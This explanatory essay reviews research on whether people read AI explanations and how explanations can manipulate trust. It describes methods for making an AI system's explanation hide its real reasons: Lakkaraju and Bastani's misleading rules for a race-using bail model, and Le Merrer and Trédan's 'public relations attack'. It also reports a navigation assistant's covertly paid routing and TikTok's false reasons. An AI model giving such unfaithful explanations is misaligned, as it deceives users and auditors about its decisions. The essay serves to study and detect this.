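Participants in the main experiment acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when they could, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research.

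Chan gave some participants a bonus that was larger if the borrowers repaid, and others a bonus that did not depend on repayment. Those with a stake in repayment were more eager to see the AI's predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew that the explanations could involve race and gender. In a version of the study that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the other group to skip the explanation.

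Reading took both groups the same effort, so effort cannot explain the gap between them. The gap also shrank when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or removed the information about race and gender. Participants were more likely to override the AI's profitable recommendation when the explanation revealed a penalty for women or non-White borrowers. Those who stood to gain from the recommendation could avoid this conflict between profit and fairness by not reading the explanation. Chan interprets the gap as wilful ignorance.

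The rule can describe their behaviour, since the person reading risks discomfort and a lost bonus, but it does not justify that behaviour. The participant avoided an awkward choice, while the borrower might lose a loan because of discrimination.

A second experiment tested whether people recognise a useful explanation. Participants had to predict whether a borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had rated as high risk. The borrower had been out of work for two years, which may have been the reason for the rating. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation that would show whether it was. They then learned, at no charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

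That fact made the explanation more valuable. If the employment gap had caused the rating, a participant could tell that the AI had misread a harmless gap and discount its warning. If something else had caused it, she should take the warning more seriously. Yet the amount participants were willing to pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when Chan led them through the reasoning step by step, in which case it increased by 23.7 per cent.

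Participants may have underestimated *p* because they treated the new fact as a substitute for the explanation, when it was mainly useful in combination with it. They did so in the situation where a human decision-maker is supposed to be most useful, when she knows something the AI does not. The guidance may also have hinted that a higher price was the right answer, so the size of the rise is less informative than the original fall.

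### When to skip and when to read

Skipping an explanation is sensible when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, as with most recommendations of films and news articles. It is also sensible when the explanation could not reveal a mistake, or when checking it would take as long as doing the task. If the stakes are high in either of these cases, the person should spend the time on a better check, such as a second opinion or the system's record of past results. Making explanations easier to check would make them worth reading for more decisions.

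Skipping an explanation is a mistake when an error would be serious and the explanation has a reasonable chance of exposing it. That chance is highest when the advice conflicts with what a person expected, or when she knows a relevant fact that the system may have missed or gotten wrong. But she has to estimate the chance before she reads. People seem to use surprise as a guide, which saves a lot of time but fails when the system's mistake matches their own. Reading an occasional explanation even when nothing looks wrong would catch some of those errors.

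Skipping an explanation can also be a mistake when the person who saves the time is not the person who bears the risk. Take the lender that wrongly refuses one applicant in 200 because of a false record. If its loan officers spent one minute on each explanation and recognised every false record, they would spend 200 minutes to find each error. An officer who counted only her own time would stop reading, because she gains nothing from finding the error, but an applicant about to lose a mortgage would think the 200 minutes worthwhile.

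## The case that explanations can be used to manipulate people

A person who skips an explanation may still trust the system more because it is there. If she does read it, she usually cannot tell whether it is true. The argument that explanations are open to abuse combines these weaknesses with the interests of the company that supplies them:

1. People tend to trust a system more if it offers an explanation, especially a plausible one.
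2. Most people do not check whether the explanation is faithful.
3. The provider controls the explanation and gains from people's trust.
4. The provider can therefore raise people's trust without deserving it.

To show that an explanation's mere presence raises trust, researchers need to compare an empty explanation with none. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) cites user studies in which simply adding explanations increased trust. Testing whether plausibility raises trust requires comparing a misleading explanation with an accurate one for the same system, since a plausible explanation might otherwise raise trust only because it is true.

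To show that people do not check explanations, we need evidence about those who read them as well as those who skip them. On Blendle, fewer than one user in ten looked at even one reason, but the others might have caught a false reason if they had read it. Evidence from people who did read explanations suggests they would not have. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones.

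Whether the provider gains when users trust its software too much depends on who pays for mistakes. A bank that builds software for its own loan officers loses money if they trust the software too much, because the bank bears the cost of bad loans. A company that sells such software to banks may profit from the sale and lose nothing on the loans, so it has more reason to want trust it has not earned.

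The argument concludes only that providers can do this. Showing that they do it would take evidence about their conduct.

### Manipulation, persuasion and honest error

Manipulation misdirects a person's judgement, while persuasion tries to change what she does by giving her true and relevant reasons to weigh. In an honest error, the provider misleads her without knowing it. The film app could do any of these.

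| What the company does | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| Recommends a film because the user liked the director's other films, and tells her so | Information |
| Adds that the film won two awards, hoping she will watch it | Persuasion |
| Tells her the film suits her profile, unaware that a fault has stopped her profile from loading | Honest error |
| Discovers the fault but keeps the line because it makes people watch more | Manipulation |
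| Recommends a film because the studio paid, but mentions only that she likes the director | Manipulation |

The company can manipulate her without saying anything false, as in the last row. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. An applicant who uses an explanation to challenge a loan refusal is both. But if a company explains its advice so that a user stays comfortable, she is the audience and the company is the beneficiary. Weller worries that such a company might soothe her with an empty explanation, and also that it might choose whichever of many faithful explanations best serves its own goals.

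In a hypothetical example from *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), Alice asks a navigation assistant for a "lively" route, and it sends her on a detour past shops that pay for passing customers. The assistant truthfully describes the area as lively, but Alice doesn't know that the payments determined her route.

A company may benefit from an explanation without manipulating anyone, as the line about the awards shows. One test for manipulation is whether the explanation would still work if the user knew why the company had chosen it. The awards would still count in the film's favour, but the remark about the director would lose much of its force if the user knew that the studio had paid.

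### Harm without intent

Explanations can also win undeserved trust when nobody is trying to deceive. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses its title term for such unintended harms and contrasts them with dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately trick users.

Their example comes from an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of lava and rolling boulders to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another described its actions without reasons, and the third displayed only Q-values, which are numerical estimates of how good each available action is. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

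Participants placed unwarranted faith in the robot's numbers, called Q-values, whether or not they had a background in AI. Those with a background found this robot the hardest to understand, yet rated it as more intelligent. Some associated mathematics with "an aura of intelligence", and many thought they could use the numbers later to predict or correct the robot's behaviour. But Q-values show only that the robot rated one action above another, not why. People without an AI background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them.

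The numbers were genuine, and the researchers had not expected them to raise trust. This was a laboratory study of people's impressions, so it does not show that anyone would have followed the robot's bad advice. Still, it shows why an explanation that misleads people is weak evidence that its designer was dishonest. Ehsan and Riedl add that a designer who learns about a pitfall can exploit it. A company that knew people trusted unexplained numbers could display them to gain trust.

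### Designs that discourage checking

A provider also decides how easy its explanations are to find and read. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes how five known categories of deceptive design could each apply to explanations.

| Category | What a designer might do |
|---|---|
| Nagging | Make a click on "Why was this recommended to me?" open an advertisement as well as the explanation |
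| Obstruction | Hide the explanation deep in the user's profile, or make it very long and technical |
| Sneaking | Use the explanation of one product to promote others |
| Interface interference | Select "hide explanations" in advance when a user signs up |
| Forced action | Withhold the reasons for a recommendation until the user has placed an order |

These designs complicate the case for skipping explanations, because the provider controls much of the time and effort it takes to read them. Suppose a loan explanation is worth three minutes of an applicant's time and takes one minute to read. If the lender spreads it over several pages so that it takes five minutes, she is right to skip it, but the lender can still tell her and any regulator that it explains its decisions.

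Chromik and colleagues also consider explanations that leave out awkward reasons. To protect the bank's reputation, a bank's system might show the loan officer only reasons that nobody could object to. But they acknowledge that some omission is hard to avoid. A model may use hundreds of inputs, and listing them all would overwhelm the reader, while any shorter list may give a distorted picture. A short list is therefore not proof of bad faith, and it matters more whether the designer chose the inputs that most affected the decision or the ones that looked best.

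Their examples are all hypothetical, so they show what a provider could do, but not how often providers do it or how much such designs would raise trust.

### A biased model that law students would deploy

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading explanation could make people trust a model they would reject if they understood it. Their model advised on bail, the decision a US judge makes about whether a defendant can go free until trial. Judges should release only people who are unlikely to flee or commit another crime. The researchers had records of about 32,000 released defendants, with 37 facts about each, and the model labelled each defendant "risky" or "not risky".

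They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which facts such a model should and should not use. Most students wanted to exclude race and gender. They most wanted to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two facts. One of its rules labelled an African American defendant risky if he was a man who did not pay rent. The model was right on about 83 per cent of the cases it had not been trained on. It consisted of simple if-then rules, so the researchers could show some participants exactly how it worked.

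They also wrote three explanations, each using a different set of if-then rules to imitate the model's outputs. They measured each explanation's fidelity, the share of cases where its rules gave the same output as the model. Fidelity differs from faithfulness because two sets of rules can reach the same answers for different reasons.

Of the original students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

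| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation that used race, gender, jail terms and failures to appear | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation that used none of these facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation that used jail terms and failures to appear, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every row. Hiding race and gender made most participants willing to deploy it, and adding the facts they hoped to see may have raised trust further. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 9.1 and 88 per cent is much less likely to be.

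These participants read the explanations carefully. They had no time limit, and the reasons they gave for their answers mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. They were still misled, because nothing in the misleading rules showed that the model worked differently. The researchers had even warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The experiment is limited evidence about trust in real systems. The participants were students rather than judges, and their answers didn't affect anyone's freedom. The question also described the explanation as the product of "state-of-the-art ML" (machine learning), which may have made it more credible. The results show what a plausible explanation can do, but without a comparison group that saw no explanation, they don't show the effect of merely having one.

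The other six students could explore different explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish that exploration works, but the result suggests that the deception succeeded partly because the provider chose the only explanation that participants saw.

### Was the trust warranted?

Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust is whether the trust changes when the system does. If the researchers in the bail study had replaced the biased model with one that followed the most trusted explanation's rules exactly, the new model would not have used race or gender, and the explanation would have been true. But participants would have seen the same page and had no reason to answer differently. Their trust did not depend on whether the model used race, so it was unwarranted on that point.

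Jacovi and Miller treat trust as applying to a particular "contract", meaning something the user expects the system to do or avoid. A user might trust the bail model to be accurate without trusting it to ignore race. Its accuracy of 83 per cent could justify some trust in its predictions, but none in its fairness.

Jacovi and Miller also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from how a system behaves, much as a patient might trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust comes from how the system reasons, and it requires a user to understand the system's actual reasoning and find that it matches what she considers good reasoning. A misleading explanation can create what looks like intrinsic trust by presenting reasoning that she approves of but the system did not use.

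Changing only the explanation is not enough to test whether trust is warranted, because people's trust should change when an explanation gives them real information about the system. For example, if a bank replaced a vague explanation with an accurate one, an applicant who learned that the software used her postcode would have good reason to trust the software less.

### How a false reason can match nearly every decision

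Fidelity of 98 per cent is not strong evidence that an explanation is true, as an invented example shows. Suppose loan software assesses 100 applicants, refusing everyone who lives in a harbour district and approving everyone else. The bank says that the software refuses people with missed payments. If the bank's rule matches 98 of the 100 decisions, its explanation has 98 per cent fidelity even though it is false.

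| | Missed payments | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the harbour district (refused) | 38 | 2 |
| Lives elsewhere (approved) | 1 | 59 |

The bank's explanation fits the 38 applicants who had missed payments and were refused, and the 59 who had missed none and got loans. It therefore matches 97 of the 100 decisions, although missed payments played no part in any of them. It matches so many because most people in the harbour district happen to have missed payments.

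A loan officer who checked ten of these cases at random would have about a 73 per cent chance of finding no mismatch. If she found one, she might put it down to simplification, since a short explanation of a complex model rarely matches it perfectly. The explanation would also harm applicants who believed it, because the 38 might spend years paying every bill on time and still be refused.

Changing one fact at a time would expose the deception. Removing an applicant's missed payments would leave the decision the same, but changing the address would reverse it. The officer could run this test only if the bank let her use the software on altered applications.

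Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still mislead. In their proof, a prohibited input and an acceptable one always have the same value. The model uses the prohibited input, the explanation names the acceptable one, and the two agree in every case. If the inputs are less closely related, their reasoning gives a limit on how often the misleading explanation disagrees with the model:

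disagreement ≤ *e* + 2*r* + *a*

Here *e* is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, *r* is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that avoids the prohibited inputs, and *a* is the extra disagreement from explaining the substitute without mentioning those inputs. With invented values of 1 per cent for *e*, 2 per cent for *r* and 0.5 per cent for *a*, the limit is 5.5 per cent, so a misleading explanation exists that matches at least 94.5 per cent of the model's outputs.

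The most important term is *r*, which is small when other facts can stand in for the prohibited ones, as a postcode often can for race. Adding more facts about each person can therefore make it easier to hide which facts the model used. Providers can also make standard explanation tools produce false explanations, so using a well-known tool does not guarantee a true one.

### Why one user cannot catch a false explanation

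Most people use advice systems remotely. A loan applicant, for example, sends her details to a lender's website and receives a decision with a reason, but never sees the software. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that someone in her position cannot tell from a single explanation whether the provider is hiding its real reason.

They compare the provider to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. Because this is illegal, he gives each person some other reason, such as their white shoes. Someone he turns away can check that she is wearing white shoes and that the reason fits the refusal, but she cannot tell from her own case whether he turns away everyone in white shoes.

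Software can do the same thing automatically. It makes a decision using the prohibited information, then builds a second model that reaches the same decision about that person using only acceptable information. The provider explains the second model and doesn't mention the first. Le Merrer and Trédan call this a "public relations attack".

The provider has many suitable second models to choose from. Suppose the only possible decisions are approval and refusal. Every rule that refuses a particular applicant has an exact opposite that approves her, so half of all possible rules using acceptable information will reach whichever decision the provider needs. Many of these rules would be absurdly complicated, but Le Merrer and Trédan also give a method for producing ordinary-looking explanations from decision trees, which reach decisions through a series of questions. The method removes each question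 about prohibited information and keeps the branch the applicant would have followed.

People can detect the deception by comparing cases. If the bouncer tells a 62-year-old that his costume is the problem but admits a 49-year-old in the same costume, the costume cannot be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an "incoherent pair", meaning two people who match on all the acceptable information but receive different decisions. They prove that a model has at least one such pair if it uses prohibited information and none if it uses only acceptable information.

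To see how hard such pairs are to find, they trained 30 neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank clients. They then replaced sensitive details in clients' profiles with those of other clients and counted how often the credit decision changed. From these rates they estimated how many pairs a user would have to test, without finding a contradiction, to be 99 per cent confident that the service was not discriminating.

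| Details replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Whether the client was a foreigner | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

Catching a dishonest service can take less work than clearing an honest one, because a single contradiction is enough. If 4.25 per cent of pairs contain a contradiction, a tester would find one after about 24 pairs on average. At 0.27 per cent, it would take about 370 pairs. A regulator or newspaper could run either number of tests, but an ordinary applicant cannot apply for the same loan hundreds of times under different identities. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a provider could also limit the number of requests or block people who send too many.

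This further weakens the argument that a few careful readers protect everyone else. Even 50 careful readers may all find nothing wrong if each examines only her own explanation. They would have to pool their cases and look for contradictions.

### Demonstrations and deployed products

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of this evidence consists of demonstrations. Lakkaraju and Bastani built the biased model themselves, Le Merrer and Trédan attacked no real lender, and Chromik and colleagues imagined their examples. Such work can show that deception is possible, but not that companies are practising it. Companies also have reasons not to lie, including legal penalties, damage to their reputation and the risk that an employee will reveal the deception.

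The reply is right about what the demonstrations prove, but the deterrents work only if someone is likely to discover the lie. If individual applicants cannot detect a false reason, discovery depends mostly on regulators, journalists or employees.

Another reply is that a dishonest company can win trust more easily with a polished design or an advertising campaign, so explanations add little danger. But people generally know that an advertisement is meant to sell them something, whereas an explanation looks like evidence about the system and may also satisfy a legal duty. Chromik and colleagues expect that a bare legal duty to explain could produce something like the cookie settings on many websites, which formally offer users a choice but do little to help them make it.

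Researchers have found misleading explanations on Facebook and TikTok. Facebook introduced a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" to explain its advertisements. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) found that these explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) examined the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. One account had never commented on anything, but 34 per cent of its recommended videos came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

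Neither the TikTok finding nor the Facebook finding establishes that the company meant to deceive anyone. TikTok's explanation was plainly false, but it could have come from a programming error, a system that fills gaps with stock phrases, or a decision to show users something reassuring. Facebook may have left some reasons out of its explanations to keep them short or to avoid embarrassment.

Evidence of intent would have to come from inside a company, such as records showing that staff knew an explanation was false and kept it because it increased trust or sales. There is good reason to believe that providers can manipulate people with explanations, and that some widely used products have given false ones. Without evidence from inside companies, it is unclear how often the deception is deliberate.

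## Does an explanation with no content raise trust?

The manipulation argument begins with the claim that people trust a system more if it offers an explanation. If the mere presence of an explanation has this effect, even one with no content should raise trust. Psychologists tested empty explanations in requests between strangers long before anyone tested them in software.

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university. An experimenter asked each of them for permission to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or a placebic one, "because I have to make copies". Everyone at a copying machine has to make copies, so the placebic reason added no information. The favour counted as small if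 the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Placebic | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was big. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script, agreeing to a favour because it comes with a reason, and think about the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

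The groups were small for such a well-known result. Langer and colleagues combined the real and placebic reasons and compared them with no reason, and that difference was statistically significant. The gap between the placebic reason alone and no reason was five people, and chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8 per cent of the time. For big favours, the advantage of a real reason was a trend that did not reach significance. One of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to show.

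In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 physicians and 40 people picked from the telephone directory. Among the physicians, 55 per cent returned it when the covering letter followed a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature, and 32 per cent when it didn't. The directory group showed no such preference (20 per cent against 37 per cent), perhaps because they were used to different kinds of letter. If empty reasons work through habit, a line such as "Recommended for you because..." should work best on people who have seen thousands of such lines.

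### Were people really not thinking?

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same copying-machine set-up and found that people do listen to reasons. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so if people were following a script, as Langer proposed, they should have agreed equally often. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce Langer's results.

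People may therefore have heard the empty reason and agreed anyway. Refusing a small favour to someone who has just given a harmless reason like "I have to make copies" might feel rude. This is only a guess, but if empty reasons work through politeness, they may be less effective coming from an app than from a stranger in a library.

### The nutrition app

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied Langer's question to software. In the study, 30 people, all with a background in IT, used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. She wanted to lose a few kilograms, but salad was her least favorite food and she preferred to avoid it if that did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

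Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw real explanations, which described how the app turned the mother's details into calorie and nutrition targets and gave the certainty of each recommendation. The table shows how many people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with statements about the app, and how many chose the salad.

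| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| The information is believable | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| I feel I understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
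| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations felt they understood how the app reached its results, although the explanations contained no information about how it did so.

The salad is the only measure of reliance, and it is weak evidence. Suppose the explanations made no difference, and four of the 20 people in the first two groups were always going to choose the salad. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, calculates how often all four would land in the placebic group by luck:

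C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043

Here C(10, 4) is the number of ways to pick four people from ten. The result is just under the usual 5 per cent threshold, but it covers only the chance that all four salad-eaters would be in the placebic group. Including the equal chance that all four would be in the other group doubles the figure to 0.087, which is over the threshold. If one salad-eater had chosen something else, even the one-sided figure would have been about 0.11.

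The questionnaire gives stronger evidence. On the direct question about trust, nine people in the placebic group agreed, compared with two in the group without explanations. Chance would produce such a gap only about 0.5 per cent of the time. But this was one of the largest gaps among several questions, so that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Eiband and colleagues did not test for significance, because their groups were so small.

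A bigger problem is that the placebic explanations had some content. One of them told people they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would hurt her results, so this promise was relevant to the choice. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. They may have responded to the promise rather than the word "because". The group without explanations saw no such promise, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

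### A maths website for teenagers

Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, used a placebic explanation that contained no promise. They studied 37 students aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises. After each of five exercises, one group read that Wiski recommended the next exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". A second group saw a real explanation, with an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how other students had done. The third group saw only the recommendation.

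The placebic sentence made no clear difference to reported trust. The students who saw it gave the website the lowest median scores of the three groups for competence and integrity, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Some noticed that the sentence explained nothing and asked for a proper reason, while one wrote "thus I trust the algorithm". Two students in the group without explanations believed they had received one.

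Students who saw the placebic sentence did, however, accept more recommendations than those who saw no explanation. A randomly chosen student from the placebic group would have about a 73 per cent chance of having accepted more than a randomly chosen student from the other group (counting a tie as half). The p-value was 0.039, but this test was also one-sided, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.08. Ooge and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. Students without explanations could go back to a list that labelled each exercise easy, average or hard, and may have used those labels instead.

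The nutrition app and the maths website therefore agree on behaviour, though neither result is secure, and disagree on reported trust.

### When meaningless explanations do harm

Visual explanations can also be meaningless. Image-recognition systems often highlight the parts of a picture that most affected their answer. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 university students 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated system. One group saw highlights on sensible features such as ears and snouts, another saw them on background or nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw no highlights.

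Afterwards, the students predicted whether the system would label 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its overall accuracy. Those who had seen meaningless highlights expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen none, although the system was equally accurate for both groups. Sensible highlights did not raise estimates above those of the group without highlights. Nourani and colleagues expected perceived accuracy to affect trust, but did not measure trust itself.

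Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) measured this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They had 286 usable responses from people who acted as a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each person judged 15 tweets alone, then again with a system's labels. The system was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. It highlighted the four words that had most influenced its label, four words picked at random, or no words.

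The last column of the table shows how often people switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one, as a share of the times they could have.

| System's accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Most influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Most influential | 2.6 | 12% |
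| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Most influential | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

Highlighting never raised reported trust, whether it was faithful or random. Random highlighting lowered trust in the two better systems. With the 76 per cent system, people could see mistakes alongside nonsensical reasons, and only the random highlights lowered trust. People reported little trust in any version of the system that was nearly always wrong.

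People using the best system reported less trust when they saw highlights but accepted more of its mistakes, so their behaviour seems to contradict their answers. This evidence is shaky because the system was so accurate that each person had about one chance to be misled. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

In the largest of these early experiments, meaningless highlights did not clearly raise or lower people's reliance on an AI. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) recruited 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs, with about 83 participants in each version of the task. Most saw an AI's guess first. Some also saw a map of the pixels that had supposedly mattered most to that guess, but in one version the map highlighted random areas near the edge of the photograph. Chu and colleagues measured reliance by how close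 people's guesses came to the AI's.

People shown random maps stayed about as close to the AI's age guesses as people shown no map. They rated the maps 4.71 out of 7 for how reasonable and easy to understand they were, not far below the 5.37 that others gave faithful maps. One participant noticed that the AI had done badly at finding faces but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded right. The result does not rule out a moderate effect, since Chu and colleagues estimate that random maps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the AI's.

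### Newer experiments

All these AI experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used systems that now look simple. A more recent experiment tested placebic sentences on much bigger groups than the nutrition app or the maths website had. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 Americans to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten invented cases. After each case, a third of them saw only the right answer. Another third also saw a placebic explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest saw the answer and a useful explanation, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

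Everyone then took a test of ten more cases without help and earned a bonus for accurate answers.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

The placebic explanations taught people nothing, as expected, but people were as satisfied with the AI that gave them as with the AI that gave useful ones. This looks like the nutrition app result. However, the group without explanations did not rate the AI, so we cannot tell whether either kind of explanation made people more satisfied with it. All three groups rated the practice session, and the placebic group was not significantly more satisfied with it than the group without explanations, although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted it would be. They did not measure trust.

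Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a similar comparison with language models in place of people. Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was likely to be, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.81 without a written explanation, 3.95 with the right one, and 3.90 with one written for a different week, while accuracy hardly changed.

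Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. However, the rise with the mismatched explanation just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). That explanation also had content, although it described the wrong week. The researchers acknowledge that results from language models are not direct evidence about how people think.

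An eye-tracking study suggests that explanations might affect people who barely use their content. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants reviewed an AI's advice on nurses' shifts. When the advice came with an explanation, they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They valued the explanations, but did not accept significantly more advice or feel significantly more confident. The researchers compare this to a placebic effect. But the explanations had real content, so participants may have looked at them because they were informative.

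### Why the results differ

The table compares each empty explanation with no explanation.

| Study | Task | Stakes | People | Empty explanation | Reported trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Let a stranger copy first | A short or long wait | 120 | Sentence | No measure | Higher for small favours, the same for big ones |
| Eiband and colleagues | Plan meals | Low, for an imaginary mother | 30 | Sentence, with a promise | Higher | Higher, but possibly by chance |
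| Ooge and colleagues | Choose maths exercises | Low, a few minutes of practice | 37 | Sentence | No clear difference | Higher, but possibly by chance |
| Nourani and colleagues | Review labels on pictures | Low | 60 | Irrelevant highlights | No measure, but lower perceived accuracy | No measure |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Find offensive tweets | Low, an imaginary job | 286 | Random highlights | Lower, except for the worst system | No consistent difference |
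| Chu and colleagues | Guess ages | A bonus for the best guessers | 1,058 | Random highlights | No measure | No clear difference |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Learn when to claim a pension | A bonus for accuracy | 189 | Sentence | No measure, but satisfaction with practice no higher | No measure |

The clearest pattern is that only highlights did harm. An empty sentence such as "The algorithm calculated it" is true of almost any recommendation, so it gives a user nothing to object to. A random highlight, such as a box around a patch of grass, indicates that the system used the grass to identify a dog. A student who believes this has good reason to expect mistakes on new pictures, so the lower estimates in Nourani's experiment may have been sensible. Shymanski and colleagues likewise treat random and false explanations as separate from placebic ones.

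How an empty explanation affects trust probably also depends on whether people notice that it is empty. Nourani and colleagues made students rate every highlight, which forced them to look at it, and chose a task where anyone could see that the highlights were silly. Chu's participants rated the maps only at the end, and it is less obvious which parts of a face reveal someone's age. If empty explanations reduce trust only when people pay attention to them, a provider risks losing the least trust among users who skim. None of these experiments compared skimmers with careful readers, so this remains a hypothesis.

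When people can see a system's errors, they have better evidence for judging it than an explanation. In the tweet experiment, accuracy affected reported trust more than highlighting did. Users of the nutrition app never found out whether the diet worked, so they had little besides the app's wording to judge it by. Much real advice also gives people no outcome to check. A refused loan applicant, for example, never learns whether she would have repaid.

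The stakes may matter as well, but the evidence for this comes from Langer's copying-machine study, where an empty reason stopped working when the favour became a nuisance. No AI experiment in the table varied the stakes, and none involved a decision that could seriously hurt anyone. Eiband and colleagues proposed trying placebic explanations in medical systems for this reason. The evidence is too weak to assume that patients or borrowers will see through an empty explanation just because more depends on it.

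Results also depend on how researchers measure trust. The maths students followed more recommendations without reporting more trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) found that people given invented explanations of song-contest predictions reported more trust but followed the predictions less often. With only one of these measures, either study could have concluded that trust rose or that it didn't, depending on the measure used.

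Empty reasons may work better when they seem to come from a person. According to Shymanski and colleagues' review of earlier work, Liu found in 2021 that placebic explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. This would fit the idea that politeness explains Langer's result. But the same review mentions an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI.

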